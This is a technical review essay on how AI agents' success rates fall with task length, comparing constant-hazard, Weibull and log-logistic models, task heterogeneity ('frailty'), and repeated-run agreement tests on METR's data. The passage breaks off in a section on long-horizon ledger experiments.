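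Part of the gap may arise because the estimates assume people with different familiarity with the code. METR's human times apply to newcomers to a project, who took at least five times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the code, a task of two to four hours could correspond to 10 to 20 hours or more on METR's scale, and a 46% success rate would roughly agree with METR's results. This would not explain all of a 33-fold gap at 80%, and the commentary uses extrapolated horizons for its comparison, which METR did not measure.

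Success on OpenAI's tasks also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

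## Constant and declining hazards

METR's logistic curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. In his 2025 essay on half-lives, Ord suggested that agents struggle with longer tasks because they have to get through every part. If a 16-hour task consists of two eight-hour tasks in a row, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

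### From steps to a half-life

The argument treats a task as a chain of steps, with the number of steps proportional to the time the task takes a person. The agent has to get every step right. Each step carries the same risk of failure, and success at one step doesn't change the risk at the next. The chance of getting N steps right is therefore roughly p^N, as before, where p is the chance of getting a single step right.

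When p, the chance of success at each step, is 99%, the agent has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. If each step takes a person one minute, its 50% time horizon is therefore about 69 minutes. Every further 69 minutes of work halves the success rate again, to 25% and then 12.5%. The 50% horizon is a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of 20-minute tasks should complete 64% of 40-minute ones.

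The constant-hazard model doesn't require anyone to identify the steps in a task. Ord points out that an hour-long task has the same predicted success rate whether it is treated as one 60-minute task, six ten-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each minute, the predicted rate is 0.99^60, or 55%, in every case. Only an exponential curve has this property. The curve also implies that a run that has got through an hour of work is as likely to get through the next hour as a new run is to get through its first. Ord thought this would be surprising for agents that can reason.

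If the hazard is constant, an agent's 50% horizon, T50, determines its horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at a success rate r is T50 × ln(r)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. In Ord's rounded figures, the 90% horizon is 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/700.

### When the premises fail

Steps can differ in difficulty without changing the curve much. If they alternate between a 0.5% risk and a 1.5% risk, the half-life is still about 69 steps. The curve changes shape only if the hard steps are concentrated in one part of the task. The hazard falls if they come early, as when an agent has to get unfamiliar software working, and rises if they come late, as when the parts of a program have to work together at the end.

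When an agent can recover from errors, one wrong step doesn't necessarily fail the task, but the survival curve can still be close to exponential. In the earlier small model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, the agent repairs five out of six errors before they become fatal. The hazard of final failure starts at zero, settles at about 0.46% per step within roughly ten steps, and stays there. An analyst who saw only the survival curve would find a nearly constant hazard, even though the agent repairs most of its errors.

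Ord took the good fit of the exponential curve as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The small model shows that the shape of the curve doesn't imply poor recovery. To learn how often agents recover, an analyst has to look at what happens after errors.

Errors may also depend on each other. If an agent misreads its instructions at step 5 and gets the next ten steps wrong as a result, those 11 wrong steps amount to one failure. An analyst who raised the per-step success rate to the power N would count that failure 11 times and make long tasks look harder than they are.

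Finally, an agent's risk of failure may not be proportional to the time a task takes people. Ord notes that people can quickly do some spatial reasoning tasks that AI can't do at all, while rote mathematics takes people a long time and AI very little. He claims only that the hazard is roughly constant on METR's tasks and leaves open whether this holds for others.

### How well a half-life fits

Ord fitted exponential curves to the success rates of six agents in the original METR study. These curves fitted better than METR's for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one parameter per agent instead of two. He did not compare the fits statistically but recommended that someone do so.

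The best agent in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference that Ord considered within the margin of error.

The constant-hazard prediction is much less accurate for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives 1 hour 10 minutes. The alternative curves that METR considered reasonable at most double that estimate.

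People's success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. On METR's graph, people succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph might combine results from people of different abilities.

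### The Weibull curve

The Weibull curve adds one number to the exponential, a shape parameter κ (kappa), which lets the hazard rise or fall. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^κ)

The hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1). When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls with time. For example, at a κ of 0.6, it drops by 24% each time t doubles.

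In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated a κ of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The human figure agrees well with the graph that had puzzled Ord. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.37 that passes through 50% success at an hour and a half gives 22% at 12 hours.

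Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

This is less conclusive than it sounds because the models all attempted the same tasks, so anything odd about the tasks affects every model's curve in the same way. One such oddity is the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI.

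Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, which makes estimates of κ too low. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 implies a κ of about 0.5 before correcting for these errors and about 0.66 after. The correction is very uncertain, but some of the apparent fall in the hazard probably comes from mismeasured task lengths.

A few failures on very short tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of two hours, but 3% of its runs fail immediately, perhaps because it formats its first command wrongly. It then succeeds on 96.4% of one-minute tasks and 48.5% of two-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.63, close to the values Hamilton found, even though the agent's hazard is constant after the first moment.

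Ord also noticed that κ stayed close to 0.6 as models improved, while the other parameter, which sets the overall level of the hazard, changed a lot. He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was so long and its 80% horizon only average. Hamilton's estimate of its κ was instead similar to the estimates for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise.

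If κ stays the same, improvement stretches the whole curve, and the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. The hazard falls by that factor too only if it is constant, although Ord argued in 2025 that it does so whatever the shape of the curve. With a κ of 0.6, a horizon doubles when the hazard at every moment falls by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, rather than the factor of 2 that the half-life model implies.

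### One 50% horizon, three forecasts

Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026) compares a constant hazard, steps that degrade, and METR's log-logistic curve. According to its full title, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, while every high-reliability forecast does. To see how far apart the forecasts can be, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes:

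| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 38.6 minutes | 24 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Success on 480-minute tasks | 6% | 16% | 25% |

The constant hazard gives the highest success rates on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. Its horizon is less than twice as long as the others' at 80% success, and between four and six times as long at 99%.

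The first half of Mahendrakar's claim can be tested with METR's fits but not with the table, where all three curves have the same 50% horizon by construction. For Opus 4.6, the Weibull curve gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes (calculated from the percentages in METR's note), compared with 12 hours for the logistic.

Across all the curves METR tried, the largest reasonable reduction in a recent model's 50% horizon was 35%. If the newest model's horizon were reduced by 35% and the horizon of a model from three years earlier stayed the same, a doubling time of 131 days would become about 142 days. The real effect on the trend is probably smaller, since the older models' horizons may also be somewhat too long.

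Results from mathematics also give some support. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential and METR's logistic to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time hardly changes is only indirect support, because he varied the human times, not the curve.

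The second half of the claim also holds, although the choice between the Weibull and the logistic makes little difference at 80%. For Opus 4.6, the two curves give 80% horizons of about 68 and 70 minutes. Extended to 99%, they give horizons of about 8 and 20 seconds.

The Weibull and log-logistic 99% horizons are close in the table because of the values chosen for κ and β, but the gap can be much larger. Ord says that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. With a κ of 0.6 and a β of 1.11, which is Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 on METR's older task suite, an agent with a 120-minute horizon would have a 99% horizon of 6 seconds on the Weibull curve and nearly 2 minutes on the log-logistic.

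Uncertainty about κ matters as much as the choice of curve. As κ increases from 0.6 to 0.9, the range for leading models, the 80% horizon of the agent in the table rises from 18 to 34 minutes, but its 99% horizon rises from 6 seconds to over a minute.

### Forecasting when agents will be reliable

Forecasters often want to know when agents will reach a certain level of reliability. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord estimated in 2025 that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and that the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after the 50% horizon.

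With the faster doubling time of 131 days, the three curves in the table give these waits:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 99.9% | 3.4 years | 4.8 years | 4.5 years |

The disagreement looks smaller in years than in minutes, because less than a year of growth makes up a sixfold difference in length. But these dates assume that the trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape.

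METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, since the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, from 59 minutes to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, from 15 to 70 minutes.

Extending both models' logistic curves to 99% reliability gives Sonnet a horizon of about 38 seconds and Opus 4.6 one of about 20 seconds, which implausibly makes the much stronger model worse at very short tasks. Differences between the versions of METR's suite and software used for the two estimates may explain some of this. The main problem is that Opus 4.6's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten its whole curve. A forecast of 99% reliability based on these curves could therefore be wrong even about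 whether agents are improving.

### Why the data can't choose between the curves

METR found that the Weibull and logistic models predict held-out results about equally well, and Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The curves differ most on tasks that agents hardly ever fail. The agent in the table would fail 0.6% of one-minute tasks with a constant hazard, 2.4% with the Weibull and 2.1% with the log-logistic. An evaluator would need a few hundred independent tasks of this length to distinguish the constant hazard from the Weibull, and nearly 20,000 to distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic.

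METR's suite has 66 very short tasks. If one of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98.5% on them, which is too low to establish a 99% time horizon of any length.

Some failures may be unrelated to task length. One of METR's alternative curves allows for this by capping success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Applying this cap to the log-logistic curve in the table lowers the 50% horizon only slightly, from 120 minutes to about 118, but lowers the 99% horizon from 23 seconds to about 10. There is no 99.9% horizon, because the capped curve never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task.

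A horizon at high reliability also depends on whether it refers to success on a typical task of a given length or average success across all tasks of that length, a distinction Moss draws in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. An agent might solve a typical task 80% of the time, an easier one 97% of the time and a harder one 35% of the time, for an average of 71%. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% success, but Moss finds that their horizons differ by about a factor of ten at 80%. "An 80% horizon of one hour" could therefore mean that the agent is 80% reliable on a typical one-hour task, or that it completes 80% of all one-hour tasks.

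### Whether agents get safer as they work

Ord's 2026 title describes the hazard as declining "as a task goes on", which would mean that a run becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. The Weibull curve in the table gives the agent a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks and 32% on four-hour tasks. On Ord's reading, half of the runs on a four-hour task are still on track after the first two hours' worth of work, and 65% of those succeed. The corresponding figure is 50% with a constant hazard and 73% with the log-logistic curve.

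The 50% figure comes from separate two-hour tasks, since METR's data don't show how runs were going partway through. It is therefore not direct evidence that failure becomes less likely as a run continues. A supervisor who believed that it does would check runs closely at the start and less closely later.

Zhao argues that the fitted curve can't support Ord's reading, because it combines changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others of the same length, the curve can show a declining hazard even if the agent's risk stays constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote but did not mention it when he changed his mind.

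## Differences between tasks and changes within a task

When some tasks are riskier per minute than others of the same length, an agent's success rate drops quickly at first as tasks get longer, because the agent fails the risky ones. The rate then drops more slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on safe tasks.

### Two kinds of task with constant risk

Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, have a constant hazard of 0.02 per minute of human time, and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.002.

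| Task length | Success on risky tasks | Success on safe tasks | Overall success | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.011 |
| 50 minutes | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 0.0072 |
| 100 minutes | 13.5% | 81.9% | 47.7% | 0.0046 |
| 200 minutes | 1.8% | 67.0% | 34.4% | 0.0025 |

The pooled hazard is an average of 0.02 and 0.002, weighted by each kind of task's share of the successes. For very short tasks the two kinds count equally, which gives 0.011. At 100 minutes only 14% of the successes are on risky tasks, so the average drops to 0.0046, although no task's hazard has changed.

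The agent in this example has a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.8, within the range that Hamilton found for leading models. An analyst who used this κ to describe single runs would wrongly conclude that the agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) uses the example of released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. The rate can fall this way even if no individual is reforming. If 80% of prisoners have a constant rate of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest have a constant rate of 0.01, the pooled rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units, because by then most of the high-risk group have already reoffended.

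Pooling can even hide a rising risk. In another of their examples, some machines in a batch are defective and break down at a high constant rate, while the rest become more likely to fail as they wear out. The pooled failure rate falls at first, as the defective machines drop out, and rises later. Engineers who stopped watching early would see only the fall, although no machine had become safer.

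### Frailty

Statisticians call a hidden difference of this kind frailty. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* gives the standard form, in which everyone shares a baseline hazard h₀(t) and each individual's frailty Z multiplies it:

h(t) = Z × h₀(t)

A person with a Z of 2 has twice the baseline risk at every age. For agents, Z is a property of the task, and a task with a Z of 2 is twice as risky per minute as a task of the same length with a Z of 1.

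Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, concluded that methods that ignore differences in frailty underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people tend to die first, so death rates in the surviving population rise more slowly than each person's own risk. Similarly, pooling many tasks into one curve can make the risk within each task appear to rise more slowly than it does, or to fall.

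Frailty can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance of success on a task with frailty Z and length t is exp(−Z × t/h), where h sets the time scale. Suppose Z follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most tasks are fairly safe and a few are very risky. The average chance of success over all tasks of length t is then

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

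This is METR's curve with a 50% horizon of h and a slope β of 1.

### What a horizon curve leaves open

Zhao proves a more general result, which allows any distribution of frailty and lets the hazard within each task follow a Weibull curve with shape w. As with κ, the hazard falls when w is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. A METR curve with slope β can come from any w that is at least β, but not from a smaller w.

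If β is below 1, the hazard within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising. If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising. If β is above 1, it must be rising, at least within this model. β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio is about a tenth, so all three patterns are possible. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, it is almost exactly a quarter.

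The pooled hazard can fall even when the hazard within every task rises. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task of t minutes is exp(−(t/10)²) for half of the tasks and exp(−(t/1000)²) for the other half. The hazard within each task then rises in proportion to time. Between 5 and 20 minutes, overall success falls from 89% to 51%, as the agent goes from completing most of the first group to failing nearly all of it. Between 20 and 100 minutes, overall success falls by only about one more percentage point. The pooled hazard therefore drops about a hundredfold, from an average of 0.037 per minute in the first interval to 0.00035 in the second. A real suite has many levels of difficulty, which makes the fall smoother.

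The Weibull fits that changed Ord's mind have the same limitation. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that w is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimate for any leading model.

The explanations predict exactly the same curve, so more tasks or more accurate human times would not help an analyst tell them apart. Mahendrakar had made this point informally. The analyst needs a different kind of data, and METR already has some because it runs each agent on the same task several times.

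### How often runs of the same task agree

Running each task more than once shows how much tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

The probability that k runs of the same task all succeed is called pass^k, a measure that comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools while dealing with users. (It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.) Wang and colleagues give the usual estimate for a task with n runs and c successes, which is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

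pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in six runs, 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.40. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.44, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. The estimate assumes that no attempt changes anything, such as a file or database, that affects a later one.

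METR reported that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to the model's 50% horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, two runs of a randomly chosen task would both succeed about 42% of the time.

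"Every time" here usually means in all of about six runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it always solved. But if it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

The pattern extends to other AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs in METR's data by system and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the system and the time the task takes a human, and the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Even that is high because many systems are very likely to succeed or very likely to fail at a given task, such as an old model attempting an eight-hour task. The other 23 percentage points come from something that the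 runs of one task share and that human time does not capture.

Nguyen and Fithian's main model allows for each task's difficulty, but it still needs an extra term for the agreement between a system's runs on the same task, because a task can suit one system unusually well or badly. The term also reduces the weight of tasks with many runs, since a sixth run that agrees with the first five adds little information.

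*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports pass^k for newer models on financial audit tasks. The last column below shows what pass^8 would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task.

| Model | One run passes | Two runs both pass | Eight runs all pass | Eight runs, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 13% | 0.1% |
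| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 18% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44% of tasks in all eight runs, never passed 13%, and had mixed results on the other 43%. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same success rate on a single run, but Gemini mostly passed the same tasks each time, while Kimi passed hardly any task in all eight runs. A user could find out which tasks to give Gemini from a few trial runs. These would be less useful for Kimi, which had only about a 59% chance of passing a task again after passing it once.

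The results for Kimi fit Princeton University's finding, in tests on other benchmarks, that agents able to solve a task often do not solve it consistently. Agreement between runs therefore varies with the model and the benchmark, so METR's figures may not apply elsewhere.

Runs can also agree for reasons other than the task's difficulty. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, recommend comparing pass^k with the single-run success rate raised to the power k. A large positive gap suggests hidden correlation, which might come from a shared prompt template or cached data instead of the task. They treat the gap as a reason to inspect the runs, and it cannot identify the cause by itself.

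### Typical tasks and random tasks

Differences between tasks of the same length also explain why Moss found a shorter 80% horizon for average success than for typical tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 0.8 minutes for average success and about 21 minutes for typical tasks. If an agent always fails more than a fifth of the tasks at some length, its average success there is below 80% even if it always completes the rest, so its horizon for average success must be shorter than that length.

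METR's figure for this model is 15 minutes, which Moss originally described as a horizon for typical tasks. METR staff disagreed in the comments, pointing out that METR fits its curve to all the runs on tasks of each length. They said the mix of hard and easy tasks therefore already flattens the curve, and METR's horizon is closer to the one for average success. Moss then withdrew the description, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

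The size of the gap between the two horizons is uncertain. For a later model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizons were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for average success, while METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, also using average success, and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss's model counts errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, it will look like an unusually hard one-hour task. He calculated his own horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

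### Using two runs to find the direction of the hazard

Zhao uses agreement between runs to recover what the horizon curve leaves open. In the example with risky and safe tasks, a single run of a 100-minute task succeeds 47.7% of the time. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the average of the squared success rates:

(0.135² + 0.819²)/2 = 0.344

This equals the success rate of a single run on 200-minute tasks in the table above. When the hazard is constant, running for 100 minutes twice carries the same total risk of failure as running for 200 minutes once. This holds for both the risky tasks and the safe ones, so it holds for any mixture of them.

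If the hazard rises within a task, later minutes carry more risk than early ones, so the chance of completing two 100-minute runs equals the chance of completing one run of less than 200 minutes. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single run is longer than 200 minutes. In Zhao's model, the single run is 2^(1/w) times as long as each of the two shorter runs. This multiplier, the stretch factor, is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.41 when w is 2, and 4 when w is one half.

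The next table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8. The agent's single-run success rates are the same in all three rows.

| Hazard within each task | Two runs both succeed on a 120-minute task | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (w = 0.8) | 33% | 50 minutes |
| Constant (w = 1) | 36% | 60 minutes |
| Rising (w = 2) | 43% | 85 minutes |

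For a given overall curve of success rate against task length, more agreement between runs suggests a rising hazard. The steepness of the curve depends on how quickly success falls with length on each kind of task and on how much the tasks differ. Differences between tasks flatten the curve. If runs agree so often that tasks must differ a great deal, and the curve is still as steep, then success on each kind of task must fall more steeply with length.

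The same reasoning applies to longer series of runs. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated in a preprint the task length at which four runs of METR's tasks would all succeed half the time. That length was shorter than the usual 50% horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's first release of run data and 2.39 in the second. With a constant hazard, the factor would be 4. In Zhao's model, these averages correspond to a w of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises.

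Merlet Echavarría presents the factor as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusions about what happens within a task. The gap would be larger if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent. In that case, with a slope of 0.8, requiring four successes in a row would cut the horizon by a factor of eight.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the two-run test to both of METR's releases. The first has 41,629 runs on 170 tasks, and the second has 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. For each model, Zhao estimated 1/w and computed a 95% interval by resampling families of related tasks. A value of 1/w above 1 means a falling hazard.

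Across the hundreds of main analyses in the two releases, no model's interval lay entirely above 1, so the test found no evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Many models' intervals include 1, however, so a falling hazard remains possible for them.

The results are stronger for the five models in the first release with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. To avoid counting agreement that arises only because runs shared the same servers on the same day, Zhao compared runs from different batches, treating runs as separate batches when at least an hour passed without a new start. Converted into stretch factors, the results are:

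| Model | Stretch factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

All five intervals for the stretch factor lie below 2. For GPT-5, two runs of a 100-minute task both succeed about as often as one run of a 123-minute task does. On a task at the model's horizon, two runs would therefore both succeed about 44% of the time, close to the 42% implied by METR's rough thirds. A stretch factor of 2 would give 32%.

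For o3 and GPT-5, the horizon curve alone weakly supports the same conclusion. Their estimated slopes in this release are slightly above 1, but Zhao gives no intervals for them. For the other three models, the evidence comes mainly from the repeated runs.

The results from the second release are less consistent. It includes ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao used every pair of runs, the intervals for nine of the ten pointed to a rising hazard. Only five models had enough runs in different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of them pointed to a rising hazard. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the other two, and the interval for its stretch factor extends just past 2.

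The result also depends on how the human times were obtained. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people completing, none of the ten models had an interval that indicated a rising hazard. With only the tasks whose times were estimated, none of the six models that could be tested did either. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median stretch factor across all eligible models was 1.58 for the full set, 1.72 for the timed tasks and 1.97 for the estimated ones, though the last figure covers fewer models.

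Both subsets have a higher median than the full set, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of task. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks or errors in the times could be responsible, but could not establish which. The findings from the first release also depend somewhat on the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only timed tasks, the results still suggested a rising hazard for only three of the release's five leading models.

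### What the test assumes

The test treats runs of the same task as independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. If something else makes their outcomes correlated, the stretch factor comes out too low and the hazard appears to rise. Comparing different batches removes influences that last for one batch, but not longer-lasting ones, such as a harness fault that affects some tasks in every batch. Zhao calculated how strong the remaining correlation between runs would have to be to bring a leading model's estimate back to a constant hazard. The required correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77 in the first release, which would be very strong, but as low as 0.26 for one model in the second.

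Another assumption is that the spread of difficulty is the same for tasks of every length. This may not hold for METR's suite, whose shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longest ones. In the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer tasks are also easier per minute. In two of Zhao's invented examples, the mix of tasks changed with length, and the estimate of 1/w was 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other, when the true value was 0.5. When Zhao dropped all tasks shorter than eight minutes, the estimates for most of the leading models still indicated a rising hazard, so the flat stretch probably does not explain the whole result.

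Any link between a task's difficulty and the decision to run it again must also be the same for short and long tasks. METR often has to restart runs because its systems break or a task needs fixing. If hard long tasks had more usable runs than hard short ones, the tasks in the analysis would no longer be a fair sample. In both of Zhao's examples of this problem, a constant hazard appeared to fall. The direction of any such error in METR's data is unknown.

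If the recorded human times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimated stretch factor will be too high, which makes a rising hazard harder to detect. Adjusting for errors of the size METR has measured lowered the median stretch factor for leading models from 1.31 to 1.27 in the first release and from 1.43 to 1.35 in the second. But experts estimating times may have given the same round number to tasks whose true lengths varied around it. Those errors would leave the stretch factor unchanged, so the adjustment would overcorrect.

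Zhao also assumes that METR's logistic curve describes how the overall success rate falls with task length. Estimates made without this assumption had intervals too wide to be useful. The assumption of a Weibull curve within tasks matters less, because Zhao proves that a stretch factor below 2 counts against a level or falling average hazard (the total risk so far divided by the time so far) whatever the curve's exact shape. The risk could still fall during part of a task.

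It is also unclear how much weight to give the five intervals together, because each is a separate 95% interval with no correction for the number of models and analyses. The five models attempted overlapping sets of tasks, so a peculiarity of the suite could affect the results for all of them, as it could have affected Hamilton's estimates of κ.

To interpret the stretch factor as a statement about a single run, an analyst has to assume that the first two hours of a four-hour task carry the same risk as a complete two-hour task of the same frailty. This is the most important assumption, and it may not hold. METR's four-hour tasks are different tasks from its two-hour ones, and they may be harder from the first minute because they involve larger programs or less familiar problems.

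Without this assumption, a stretch factor below 2 means only that the total risk of a task grows faster than its human time, so a four-hour task carries more than twice the risk of a two-hour one. This would be true if agents accumulated errors as they worked, or if their risk stayed level throughout each run but was higher on longer tasks. A supervisor would want to check more often towards the end of a run in the first case, but could space the checks evenly in the second. No task in METR's data appears at two lengths, so the runs fit both explanations equally well.

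## Whether risk grows as a task gets longer

METR's repeated runs could mean either that an agent's risk rises as it works or that longer tasks are riskier from the first step. To distinguish these possibilities, some researchers have models repeat one simple operation many times, so that step 100 requires the same work as step 1. Others lengthen the tasks they give to agents.

### A running sum

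Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model had the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan. The researchers ran 100 conversations with each of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without reasoning first.

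All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversations continued. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't come from counting the same mistake repeatedly.

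The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length accounted for part of the decline. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

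Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to solve the problem instead of continuing the pattern. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

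### A ledger scored in parts

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B 400 records one at a time, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared in an earlier record, the model had to flag a duplicate instead of giving the sum. Serval scored these parts separately in 20 runs on each of two machines.

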